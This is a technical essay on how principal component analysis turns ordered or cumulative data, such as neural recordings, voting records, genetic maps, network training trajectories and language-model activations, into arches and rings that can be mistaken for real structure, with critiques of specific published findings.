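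| Spread of the delays | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = w/2 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| σ = w | 73% | 20% | 5% |
| σ = 2w | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

PC1 is a single bump, PC2 crosses zero once, and PC3 crosses it twice. In the last row, the participation ratio is exactly 3, although every neuron has the same response.

This seems to have happened in real recordings. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* reports several components related to the animal's decision in neurons recorded during a working-memory task. The second and third closely resemble the first and second time derivatives of the leading one. The paper describes these extra components as likely artifacts, because the neurons came from different sessions and the timing of a self-paced response can vary by up to hundreds of milliseconds.

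Astronomers get the same result from pulsars, rotating stars that send out regular radio pulses. *Characterizing the effects of pulse shape changes on pulsar timing precision* (2024) applies PCA to the differences between individual pulse profiles and their average. If a pulse with one peak changes only in its arrival time, the first component is the slope of the pulse. The pulse shape itself does not appear as a component because subtracting the average removes it. When the timing errors are not small compared with the pulse's width, higher derivatives appear as further components. Each successive component tends to cross zero more often, mainly because it must be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

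If the pattern can shift by any amount around a ring, PCA gives sines and cosines whatever the pattern's shape. Konstantin (2012) demonstrated this in a blog post with a list of 250 numbers, made of 50 random levels that each lasted five places. PCA of 1,000 randomly shifted copies of this jagged list gave sines and cosines. When all shifts are equally likely, the covariance between two places depends only on their separation, so the argument for the ring applies exactly. The eigenvalues are then the power spectrum of the original list, and the slowest wave comes first only if the list has the most power at that wave's frequency.

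A travelling wave is a physical example of a shifted pattern, because each neuron repeats its neighbour's activity after a delay. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* cites such waves as one proposed explanation of the rotations found in motor cortex.

Dyer and Kording suggest handling shifts with convolutional models, which can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. Such a model could describe the delayed bell curves with one shape and one delay per neuron, whereas PCA needs several components. But Dyer and Kording also warn that more flexible methods can produce false structure too. They give the example of jPCA, which is designed to find rotations and has found them in data that contain none.

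### The horseshoe

The argument doesn't depend on time. Statisticians long ago found the same arch in data that merely had an order. They call it the horseshoe, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, credit its discovery to David Kendall, who was working in 1970 on seriation, the problem of putting archaeological finds in order. Ecologists see it so often that the standard methods for some of their data include a step to remove it.

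Diaconis and colleagues studied the votes of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They kept the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of 669 roll calls, and measured the distance d between two members as roughly the share of roll calls on which they disagreed. They then replaced d with

1 − exp(−d)

which is almost the same as d for members who vote alike but grows more slowly for members who don't. The reason for the change was that they trusted the small distances more than the large ones. Multidimensional scaling placed the members on two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA applied directly to the votes gave a similar picture.

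Three members at 0, ½ and 1 on a left–right scale are enough to show where the bend comes from. The exact distances between them are ½, ½ and 1, which would give a straight line on the map. The formula changes these distances to 0.39, 0.39 and 0.63. The points would lie on a straight line only if the longest distance were 0.79, twice the shorter one, so they form a triangle with an angle of about 107 degrees at the middle member.

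Diaconis and colleagues explain the whole curve with a simple model of voting. Each member has a fixed position on the scale, and each bill has a cut-point. Members to the left of the cut-point vote one way and those to the right vote the other. If the cut-points are spread evenly, the share of bills on which two members disagree is the distance between their positions.

This model is very close to the random walk. Neighbouring members on the scale vote differently only on bills with a cut-point between them. Each bill has at most one cut-point, so the vote on it changes at most once along the scale, and the steps from member to member are exactly perpendicular. With evenly spaced members and many bills, the steps are also nearly equal in length. PCA of the votes must then return the cosines of a random walk, with the same shares of the variance.

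PC1 ranks the members from left to right, while PC2 separates the centre from both extremes. The model has only one political dimension, and PC1 determines PC2, as it does in a random walk. A political scientist might still mistake PC2 for a second dimension, such as moderation or willingness to compromise.

Real votes fit the model only roughly. Members at the political extremes, for instance, are slightly nearer the centre than the tips of the horseshoes are. The model explains the bend in each party's curve but not the gap between the two curves, which shows that the parties differ by more than a gradual change along one scale.

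### Waves on maps of genetic variation

In two dimensions, the waves become patterns on a map, and geneticists argued for decades about what such patterns mean. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations. In *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008), John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that these patterns resemble the sinusoids that PCA generally produces from spatial data.

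No migration is needed to get them. If people mostly have children with partners from nearby, genetic similarity falls with distance, and the covariance between two places depends mainly on their separation. Consider a rectangular region three units long and two units wide, with the same decline in similarity in every direction. The waves that fit in it have j half-cycles along its length and k across its width, and slower waves come first, which means smaller values of

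(j/3)² + (k/2)²

PC1 is therefore a gradient from one end of the region to the other (j = 1, k = 0), and PC2 is a gradient across it (j = 0, k = 1). PC3 gives diagonally opposite corners similar values. PC4 contrasts the middle with both ends, a pattern that could easily be mistaken for an expansion out of a central homeland.

Novembre and Stephens did not rule out the migrations. A migration can leave a gradient, but gradual mixing between neighbours leaves one too, so the gradient does little to distinguish them. The first two components do reflect location. When a sample covers Europe evenly, a PCA plot of people's genes looks much like a map of the continent. If most of the people sampled came from Spain, the plot would look more like a distorted map of Spain.

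### Lines and rings

Years are ordered in a line, but months are ordered in a ring, because December is as close to January as January is to February. This difference determines the shape of the PCA plot. When the order is a line, each component has half a cycle more than the one before, the eigenvalues are all different, and plotting PC2 against PC1 gives an open arch. When the order is a ring, as in the closed random walk, sines and cosines come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, and the first two components trace a closed loop.

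The shares of variance differ clearly between the two. For the smooth noise in the table, the correlation length is one fifth of the line or of the way round the ring, and the effect of the line's ends is left out:

| Data | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a line | 61% | 15% | 7% | 4% |
| Random walk that returns to its start | 30% | 30% | 8% | 8% |
| Smooth noise on a line | 55% | 30% | 11% | 3% |
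| Smooth noise on a ring | 46% | 46% | 4% | 4% |

When two eigenvalues are equal, chance decides how PCA rotates the pair of components, and so which direction becomes PC1. *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in climate research. Two well-known pressure patterns over the South Pacific differ by only about one percentage point in the variance they explain. Across repeated runs of 17 climate models, the two patterns swapped places in 0% to 93% of runs, depending on the model. Such swaps and rotations turn or reflect the picture of a loop without changing its shape, but they matter to anyone interpreting PC1 on its own.

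Two equal eigenvalues are not enough to show that the data form a ring. A square region on a genetic map also gives two gradients with equal eigenvalues, but the points fill a square. The similarity between the first and last items is a more direct check, because they are as similar as any other neighbours on a ring but among the least similar pairs on a line. This distinction matters for the circular arrangements of weekdays that researchers have found in language models, since the order of the days repeats.

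A loop still doesn't show that anything rotates or oscillates over time. Konstantin's shifted lists lie on a ring because the shifts wrap around, even though none of the lists changes over time.

An open arch is evidence that the data have an order, with similarity falling steadily with distance along it, which can be useful when nobody knew the order beforehand. Diaconis and colleagues mention an ecological study that divided Belgium into squares ten kilometres wide and produced a very pronounced horseshoe. The order of the squares along the horseshoe closely followed altitude, so the arch revealed a real influence on the data. The bend is not evidence that the middle altitudes were a turning point, because any steady gradient would produce it.

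The arch also distorts spacing. For evenly spaced items, PC1 is half a cycle of a cosine, which is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The first tenth of the items covers 2.4% of PC1's range, while the middle tenth covers 15.6%. Items near the ends of the order therefore look crowded, and a series that moves at a constant rate seems to start slowly, speed up and then slow down.

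## Curves in training trajectories

The weights during training are a running sum of updates, so PCA of their trajectory produces slow waves even if the updates are unrelated. Researchers were already making PCA plots of training runs two years before Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein pointed this out, and many still make them.

### How much variance two components should hold

In *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA* (2016), Lorch proposed projecting the weights at successive moments of training onto their principal components and plotting the result as a path. Li and colleagues developed the idea in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017). They saved the weights after each epoch (one pass through the training data), subtracted the final weights from every earlier set, and used PCA to find the two directions with the most variation. They then drew the path over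 a contour map of the loss in the plane of those two directions. The plane captured 40% to 90% of the variation, and they concluded that the path is "very low dimensional".

Newer papers report similar numbers. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) finds that the first two components capture more than 90% of the variance for networks that learn to solve differential equations. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) finds the same for LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, and infers that the later components are much less relevant. The blog post *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* presents PCA as one tool for identifying distinct phases of training.

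These percentages look remarkable if one thinks of the saved weights as unrelated points. For 200 unrelated points in a space of millions of dimensions, two components would hold about 1% of the variance. But successive weights are closely related, and a random walk already puts 76% of its variance in two components. Ordinary features of training and of the analysis push the figure higher, as one can work out by adapting the random-walk formulas:

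| Random walk | PC1 | PC2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 61% | 15% | 76% |
| Steps that shrink exponentially and die out long before the end | 69% | 13% | 82% |
| Momentum of 0.9842, over 1,500 steps | 68% | 16% | 84% |
| Drift of 5.5% of the random step length, over 1,000 steps | 84% | 6% | 90% |
| Equal steps, measured from the end point without subtracting the mean | 81% | 9% | 90% |

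The last row is relevant to the 2017 result because Li and colleagues measured every position from the final weights. Many PCA programs subtract the mean anyway, in which case the first row applies. In a program that doesn't, the first two components would capture 90% of the variance of a pure random walk, which is the top of the range they observed. The bottom of their range, 40%, is even weaker evidence of low dimension, because two components capture less of the variance of such a path than of a random walk, as one would expect if the weights had settled near a minimum and were moving around it.

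Shares above 90% suggest that the weights moved steadily in some direction, but not that they moved only in that direction. Over 1,000 steps, a drift per step about a twentieth the size of a random step is enough to produce such a share.

The 2026 paper finds that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the plane of the first two principal components, and suggests that training may never reach the non-convex parts of the landscape. But the weights don't lie in that plane. If the plane holds 90% of the variance, the weights' typical distance from it is √0.1, or 32%, of their typical distance from their average position. The loss at the real weights can therefore differ considerably from the loss at their projections. The paper also remarks that the path looks closest to a straight line in the first two components, but the same is true of a random walk.

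Some details in Li and colleagues' plots are better evidence than the variance shares. Early in training, the paths tend to cross the loss contours at right angles. PCA does not use the loss, so there is no reason to expect it to produce that alignment. The paths also have a kink where the experimenters reduced the step size, whereas the arch from a walk with equal steps bends smoothly and turns halfway through.

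### A linear model and ResNet-50

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with real training runs of two models. They trained a linear classifier for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to an accuracy of 29.1%. They also trained ResNet-50-v2 for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, to an accuracy of 71.46%.

They recorded ResNet's weights at every step in three windows of 1,500 steps, at the beginning, middle and end of training, and also at every hundredth step of the whole run. For the linear model, the plots show windows of 1,000 steps and every tenth step of the whole run. PCA on ResNet's 25 million weights was not feasible, so they first projected the weights at random onto 30,000 dimensions. The projection typically changes the inner product of two steps by about 1/√30,000, or 0.6%, of the product of their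 lengths, so the Gram matrix and its curves change very little.

In the middle of training, ResNet's plots were almost identical to those of a random walk. The match was closer for ResNet than for the linear model, even though ResNet had learned to recognise most of its images and the linear model had not. The curves therefore provide very little evidence about whether a network is learning. They also don't show that its updates are random, because non-random updates at right angles to each other would give the same curves.

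The trajectory differed from a random walk mainly in its variances. PC1 held a larger share of the total, particularly at the end of training, and the arms of the parabola turned slightly outwards. Momentum could explain part of this. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet with a momentum of 0.9842, which by their formula raises PC1's share in a 1,500-step window from 61% to about 68%. They attribute the excess to drift, and infer that ResNet moves in a consistent direction over long stretches of training. This is a real finding about training, but the evidence for it is the departure from the random walk rather than the curve.

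The linear model behaved differently. At the start of training, its path was more directed than a random walk. By the middle, the variances of the components beyond PC1 had flattened, as they do in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, where a pull towards the minimum balances the noise. By the end, noise dominated the higher components.

Over all of training, both models gave lopsided versions of the usual curves, with long tails from the large early updates. To test whether shrinking steps could explain this, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear regression on artificial data with 10,000 dimensions, and the training steps shrank exponentially. They then generated a random walk with the same number of dimensions, whose steps shrank at the same rate. The two sets of plots looked very similar.

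*GradVis* (2019), a paper on visualising the loss during training, overstates their criticism when it says that PCA always gives the same patterns for training trajectories, which would make the plots useless. The linear model and ResNet differed from each other, and both differed measurably from a random walk. The plots can be useful to someone who first works out what arch to expect, but not to someone who interprets the arch itself.

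Researchers can misread the arch even when they know their data are random. Two people working on networks for modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) were using a sampler that explores the weights near a trained solution by repeatedly moving them slightly downhill and adding random noise. The sampler looked stable and unbiased on every large-scale measurement, but a plot of its first two principal components showed an orderly curve. They concluded that it must be drifting in some hidden set of directions, and one of them warned others about the problem. But the large-scale measurements had been right, and he later got the same kind of picture by running PCA on a plain random walk.

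### Claims that training is low-dimensional

Mao and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024 that many deep networks explore the same low-dimensional manifold as they train. They tracked the networks' predictions rather than their weights. Using predictions doesn't remove the artifact. Predictions also change gradually from step to step, so a single run should look low-dimensional in either space.

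If networks with different designs really share a few components, as claimed, random steps are not the explanation. Independent random walks from a common start move in perpendicular directions, so PCA needs a new component for almost every one of them. A more ordinary explanation is that all the runs start in roughly the same place and end in roughly the same place. An untrained classifier gives the possible answers roughly equal probability, and a well-trained one gives nearly the correct answers on its training data. The interesting question is whether the runs also deviate from the straight line between those places in the same way.

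In 2022 Tao Li and colleagues, a different group from the one that drew the contour maps, recorded a network's weights during training, used PCA to fit a subspace to them, and then trained the network with its weights confined to that subspace. If a few dozen directions are enough for successful training, that may not mean training only ever needed a few dozen.

But a subspace fitted to a run nearly contains the point where the run stopped, whatever the run was doing. Take a random walk of many steps. Its even-numbered components finish where they started, and each odd-numbered component j accounts for a share 8/(π²j²) of the squared distance from start to end. If one keeps the first k components, with k even, the share left out is about

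4/(π²k)

The first 40 principal components leave out 1% of the squared distance between the walk's start and end. The subspace they span, drawn through the starting point, therefore passes within 10% of the start-to-end distance from the final position, even though the walk took every step in a new direction. With ten components, it passes within 20%.

A second run confined to this subspace can do well by returning to the first run's solution. Its success shows that a good solution lies in or near the subspace, which the first run had already made likely, but not that the first run could have succeeded without moving in other directions. A subspace fitted only to the early part of training would be a better test. For a random walk, such a subspace contains almost none of the later movement, so if confined training reached a much lower loss than the early part had, the way the subspace was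 chosen could not easily explain the result alone.

Song, Ahn and Yun challenged a related idea in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates the downhill direction from a small batch of data at each step. Its updates lie largely in the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The loss stopped falling when Song and colleagues kept only the part of each update in those directions, but training worked about as well as before when they removed that part. Their subspace comes from the curvature of the loss, not from PCA on a trajectory, so the result doesn't directly refute Tao Li and colleagues, but it does show that the directions with most of the movement can contribute little to the learning.

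### Twenty-four transformers in one plane

A trajectory plot is much more informative if it includes several runs and known reference points. For instance, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do linear regression from examples. Each input sequence contains 16 examples, and each example pairs eight numbers with a result, which is their weighted sum plus noise. The model has to infer the weights, called the task, and predict each result from the examples before it.

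Carroll and colleagues trained 24 models from the same initial weights, each with two layers and 2.65 million parameters. They varied the number M of different tasks in the training data from 1 to 32,768, and trained one of the models on an unlimited supply of tasks.

One ideal strategy is a memorising predictor, which averages the M training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples, and makes the smallest possible error on those tasks. The other is ridge regression, which assumes only that tasks come from a bell-shaped distribution, so it also works on new tasks. With up to 128 tasks, the finished models behaved like the memorising predictor, and with 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. Models trained on between 16 and 128 tasks first approached ridge regression during training and then moved away from it, which Carroll and colleagues call "transient ridge".

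To plot this, they represented each model at each checkpoint by its 8,192 predictions on a fixed set of 512 sequences. They took 2,203 checkpoints from each of the 24 models, stacked the predictions into one matrix and applied PCA. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. In the plane of these components, the paths of models trained on few tasks ran straight to the memorising predictor, and those of models trained on very many tasks ran straight to ridge regression. For numbers of tasks in between, the paths bent towards ridge regression before turning away to the memorising predictor.

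If the 24 models followed independent random walks from a common start, the first two components together would hold about 7% of the variance, and each walk would trace a straight ray. If all 24 followed one shared random walk, the components would hold 76%, and every path would bend the same way. The observed 27.5% lies between these values, so the models moved partly together, as expected for models with the same starting weights and related tasks.

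Noise does not explain the differences between the paths as easily. A shared random walk would not bend the paths of some models and leave others straight depending on how many tasks they had seen. But models with similar M have similar training data, and PCA can arrange any such ordered series along an arch, so a neat arrangement of the end points by M would not mean much on its own.

The positions of the two ideal strategies are useful because Carroll and colleagues left them out of the PCA fit and projected them into the plane afterwards, so they did not directly shape the plane. A model that ends near one of them in the full space of predictions will also end near it in any projection, but the reverse doesn't hold. With 72.5% of the variance outside the plane, a path could pass over ridge regression on the plot and still be far from it in the full space. Carroll and colleagues therefore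 also measured the distances between the models and the two strategies in the full space, without PCA. Those distances show which models come close to ridge regression partway through training.

The strongest evidence is that, for models trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the turning point of the PC2 curve coincided with the minimum of the error on new tasks. This error fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, reaching its minimum at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. The PCA used only predictions on one training task, so the two measurements come from different inputs.

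Carroll and colleagues warn in an appendix that turning points in such plots do not necessarily reflect anything meaningful and should ideally have independent support. They say they interpret the bends as meaningful only because the bends agree with the error on new tasks. They also find that PC2 draws more on predictions early in a sequence, where the two strategies differ most. PC1 closely follows the error on the task used for the PCA, but this is weak evidence because the half-cosine of a random walk would also match a steadily falling error curve quite well.

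The choice of checkpoints also affects the curves. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with logarithmically spaced ones, which are dense early in training. The first 1,000 of the 150,000 steps supply less than 1% of the evenly spaced checkpoints but about 40% of the logarithmic ones. PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so the spacing determines how much early training influences the result. The logarithmic checkpoints alone gave curves similar to those from the combined set, but the evenly spaced ones alone gave fairly different curves. The error on new tasks at a given step does not depend on which checkpoints are chosen.

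### Turning points and developmental stages

Some researchers think the warning about arches can be taken too far. They suggest that if a network develops in stages, PC1 will track how far it has developed. The turning point of PC2 would then fall midway through the network's development, which could be far from the middle of the training run. Later components would divide the development more finely, and their turning points would help locate individual stages.

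This is a conjecture from an informal online discussion. Its proposer reported seeing the pattern in a few systems and making some progress on a proof before moving on to other work. They advised readers to be skeptical of it.

An off-centre turning point doesn't confirm the conjecture, because noise can also produce one. In a random walk whose steps shrink exponentially, PC2 turns when the step length has fallen to about 44% of its initial value. If the step length halves every 10,000 updates, the turn comes at roughly update 12,000 in any run that lasts much longer than that. Most of this walk's movement happens early, but the walk has no stages.

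Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, identified stages of training mainly by the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution is. They estimated it by running a noisy sampler near the current weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. If many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, the rise is small and the solution counts as simple. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off, and used PCA only to corroborate the boundaries.

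For their two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, the first three principal components of the outputs during training explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance. For a small transformer trained on linear regression, the figures were 65%, 8% and 5%. A random walk gives 61%, 15% and 7%, so these shares are not evidence of stages in training. In an appendix, they treat the curves of a random walk as the null hypothesis.

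Hoogland and colleagues looked for a more specific feature, which they call a form. At a form, every plot of two components must show a cusp (a sudden turn) or a vertex (a point where the curve briefly seems to orbit a fixed centre) at the same time. The ideal curves of a random walk don't meet this condition. Halfway through the walk, the plots of PC2 against PC1 and PC3 against PC2 each have a vertex, but the plot of PC3 against PC1 only changes from bending one way to bending the other. However, drift and shrinking steps distort these curves, so in real data a point that almost meets the condition could be mistaken for a form.

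In the language model, the forms appeared at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to stage boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The match was looser in the regression model, where forms appeared at steps 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100 and the boundaries were at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. A fourth form, at 168,900, fell in the middle of a stage, and Hoogland and colleagues took this as a hint that the stage might have two parts. Three components of a random walk have three turning points in total, so one or two near matches with a list of four boundaries could easily be chance.

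The evidence for the stages comes from measurements of what the models could do, none of which involves PCA. At step 900, the first boundary, the language model's predictions were closest to the statistics of word pairs. After that, it began to use the positions of tokens and got better at predicting common longer sequences. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, some attention heads began to focus on the previous token. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, others became induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict what comes next. Over the same period, the model got better at using earlier text to predict later text.

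The theory behind the learning coefficient assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which isn't true during most of training. The exact boundaries between stages also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much smoothing is applied and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau. But Hoogland and colleagues compared five training runs of the language model and found the first four stages in all of them. They also found all five stages in each of five runs of the regression model.

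Agreement between runs would be much less convincing for the PCA curves. Hoogland and colleagues note that Olsson and colleagues had already seen a sharp turn in the trajectories of transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. An artifact of PCA would also appear at every scale, so the turn is informative only when it coincides with a change in the model's behaviour. Researchers could test the clock conjecture directly by moving a stage boundary, for instance by introducing part of the training data later. If the conjecture is right, the turning point should move with the boundary, even when the step lengths stay the same.

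## Curves in language model activations

In a language model, the points on a curve may be successive layers, successive token positions, or words with a natural order, such as the days of the week. The artifact to expect depends on the type of ordering. Activations at successive layers form a running sum, so a random walk is the natural comparison. Activations across positions or words do not form a running sum, and an orderly curve through them has to come from similarities that the model learned.

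### Paths through the layers

Adding a layer's output to the residual stream has the same form as one step of Euler's method, which approximates a system's path over time by adding up small changes. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) says this resemblance led people to treat depth as time and a token's states as a trajectory. It also argues that the motion from layer to layer "under-determines the computation".

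For a prompt p, the state after layer ℓ is

hℓ(p) = h₀(p) + (b₁ + … + bℓ) + (e₁(p) + … + eℓ(p))

Here bⱼ is the average of what layer j adds over all prompts, and eⱼ(p) is how much its addition for prompt p differs from that average. If all the bⱼ point the same way, the shared part follows a straight line. If they are unrelated, the shared part behaves like a random walk, and every prompt's path follows the same arch.

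Even when a thousand prompts trace the same curve, the curve can still be an artifact. In a PCA of all the prompts together, the part of each step that the prompts share adds up, while the parts specific to each prompt point in unrelated directions. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the shared part can determine both PC1 and PC2 even if it makes up only a few per cent of each step's squared length.

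Where the curve turns is also weak evidence of a change at that layer, because steps tend to get longer with depth, which moves the turn later. In a 24-layer walk whose steps grow by 9% per layer, PC2 turns at about layer 17 instead of in the middle, although nothing special happens there.

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) proposes five measures, including length and curvature, that use all the dimensions instead of a projection. These measures still need to be compared with those of a random walk, whose values are not what its PCA plot would suggest. In the full space, a random walk turns by about 90 degrees at every step, and the distance between the ends of a 32-step walk is 18% of the path's length.

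### Drift and diffusion in GPT-2

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe layer trajectories as drift plus noise. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces, fed them to a 24-layer version of GPT-2 with a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, and followed the last token of each piece through the layers. The paths formed a tight bundle. The directions used for the plot were computed from the last layer's points alone, so the cosine derivation doesn't apply directly to it.

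Their model predicts a token's position τ layers ahead:

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w

R(t) contains the directions in which the cloud of tokens spreads at layer t, ordered by the amount of spread, and Λ stretches the cloud along each of them. The remainder, w, behaves like Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, about 0.64 e^(0.18(t + τ)) per coordinate. This noise represents everything about a prompt that the position of one token leaves out, not randomness in the network, which is deterministic here.

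Sarfati and colleagues found that the predicted and real clouds agreed closely, but their method guarantees much of this agreement. The prediction for layer 20, for example, uses layer 20's own directions and sizes. Without the noise term, the predicted cloud therefore has exactly the same spread around the origin as the real one in every direction, whatever the network does. The comparison tests their model only on the positions of individual tokens within the cloud.

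The variance of the noise depends on the layer where the prediction ends but not on how many layers it spans, which is also unlike a random walk. If noise accumulated from layer to layer at the fitted rate, a ten-layer prediction would have about five times the error variance of a one-layer prediction ending at the same layer (ignoring the stretching). One possible reason is that the method matches directions by rank. Directions of similar size can swap ranks between neighbouring layers, which makes the prediction for them wrong after just one layer.

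Training clearly affects the bundle. With random weights, the same text gave straight, nearly parallel paths, and when Sarfati and colleagues randomised only layers 13 to 24, the tokens stopped at layer 12 and only spread out around it. Random layers add too little to move a token far, so this comparison can't distinguish a curved computation from a sum of large, unrelated steps. Sequences of random tokens followed a path close to that of real text, though a flat boundary could separate the two at every layer. Most of the shared path therefore comes from the network rather than the meaning of the text.

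Sarfati and colleagues tested this more directly. They kept only the 256 largest of the 1,024 directions after each layer and still recovered most of the model's next-token probabilities. Those directions describe the differences between tokens at a single layer, which have no order. The test also measures the model's output rather than the shape of a plot.

### Rotations that a random walk also makes

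In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as neuroscientists study a population of neurons. For each of 1,000 text samples, they recorded the last token's activations at 64 points, one before every attention module and every MLP. PCA gave curved paths, and so did an autoencoder trained to compress each activation into two numbers and reconstruct it. They report no comparison with a random walk.

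They were surprised by how strongly each coordinate correlated, across samples, with its own value at the next point. The correlation was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. In a random walk with equal steps, the correlation between positions t and t + 1 is √(t/(t + 1)), which is 0.82 after two steps, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after sixty. This holds for every coordinate, whatever the choice of axes.

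Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each of the 4,096 coordinates against its own slope across the layers. They liken the resulting curves to unstable periodic orbits. The curves made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero when the layers were in random order. But almost any fluctuating series turns clockwise in such a plot, because the point moves right while the slope is positive and left while it is negative.

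A random walk of 64 points should make about 11 rotations, which is almost exactly the observed number. This assumes that the steps are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the slope at each point is half the difference between the next value and the previous one. If the axes are scaled so that movements spread equally along both, the direction of travel turns on average by 90°/√2, or about 64 degrees, from one movement to the next, and a series of 64 points has 62 such turns.

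The shuffled control probably gave zero because it broke the link between each value and its slope. Shuffling the activations first and then computing new slopes also produces clockwise rotation.

Mutual information between neighbouring points fell sharply in the early layers, which seems not to fit a random walk. This measure captures non-linear dependence as well as correlation, and in a walk with normally distributed steps it would rise with the correlation. But the published formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the interval width, so its result falls when activations spread out, as these do, even if the dependence is just as strong.

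Fernando and Guitchounts provide the best evidence for more than a running sum. They moved the activation to other places in the plane of PC1 and PC2 and let the model continue. If the later layers only added their usual vectors, the displaced path would run parallel to the original. Instead, paths displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the original. This tendency was much weaker for paths displaced at layer 0 or 31.

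This experiment used one sentence, and the replacement activation kept only two coordinates and set the rest to their average. It also does not show what causes the return. The model might correct errors, as Fernando and Guitchounts suggest, or attention might return the token by copying information from other positions. Either would be a real property of the network, but the curve in the PCA plot is not evidence for either explanation.

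### Helices and spirals over token positions

GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. In 2023, Yedidia found that these vectors form a helix, and Song and Zhong reported a spiral over token positions.

Smoothness is enough to produce a short helix. If similarity falls steadily with distance, the first three components are roughly cos φ, cos 2φ and cos 3φ, as in a random walk. As PC1 moves from one end to the other, the point (PC2, PC3) goes round the centre about one and a quarter times, so a three-dimensional plot looks like a piece of a coil.

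Plotting component k against component k + 1 gives a curve with about (2k + 1)/4 turns, so components 6 and 7 give more than three. Searching the components for the clearest helix can therefore produce one with many turns even when the data are smooth noise.

Unlike a coil caused by smoothness alone, a real helix with many turns has two principal components with the same frequency and about equal variance, both ranked above the slower waves that smoothness favours. Its turns also keep their length when only the first half of the positions is analysed, whereas the coil's turns shrink to fit the shorter range.

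Position vectors can form a genuine helix even if the model computes nothing with it. Partly for this reason, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguish Yedidia's helix from their own circular features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They describe the position vectors as separate from the rest of the model's parameters, with a causal role only through the way attention masks positions. The shape of the helix or the spiral is not enough to determine whether smoothness fully explains it.

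### Do the weekdays really form a ring?

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and grouped similar directions into clusters. In three of the GPT-2 clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century were each arranged in a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score for features that do not split into simpler ones.

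The order of the days around the circle is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven points on a circle can have 6!/2 = 360 different orders if direction and starting point don't matter, so a random arrangement would match the order of the week once in 360 tries on average. Engels and colleagues showed the components in which the circle was clearest, usually the second and third. Choosing the best of the ten pairs among five components could raise the chance of a match to about one in 36. But twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders.

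Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the order of the days of the week without choosing a plane. In all three models they studied, the shortest closed route through the seven days' average activations, measured in all dimensions, followed calendar order.

The correct order alone doesn't prove that the days form a ring, because days on an open arch would also be in order, with one large gap between the last and the first. For seven points on the arch of a random walk, that gap would be about 130 degrees, as seen from the centre. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days all the way round, where equal spacing would give 51. The weekdays therefore form a ring. The years of the 20th century probably form a strongly bent arch, since there is no reason for 1999 to be next to 1900.

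### What changes when researchers move the point

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. The circles had looked clear in GPT-2, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can have the circle and still be unable to do the arithmetic.

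In the two larger models, they fitted a circle within the first five principal components at the token for the starting day or month. They then moved the activation to another day's position on that circle and set all its other variation to the average. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new day scored 2.58 logits (the model's raw scores) higher than the old answer, or odds of about 13 to 1. With a circle taken from the sparse autoencoder, the lead was 2.01 logits.

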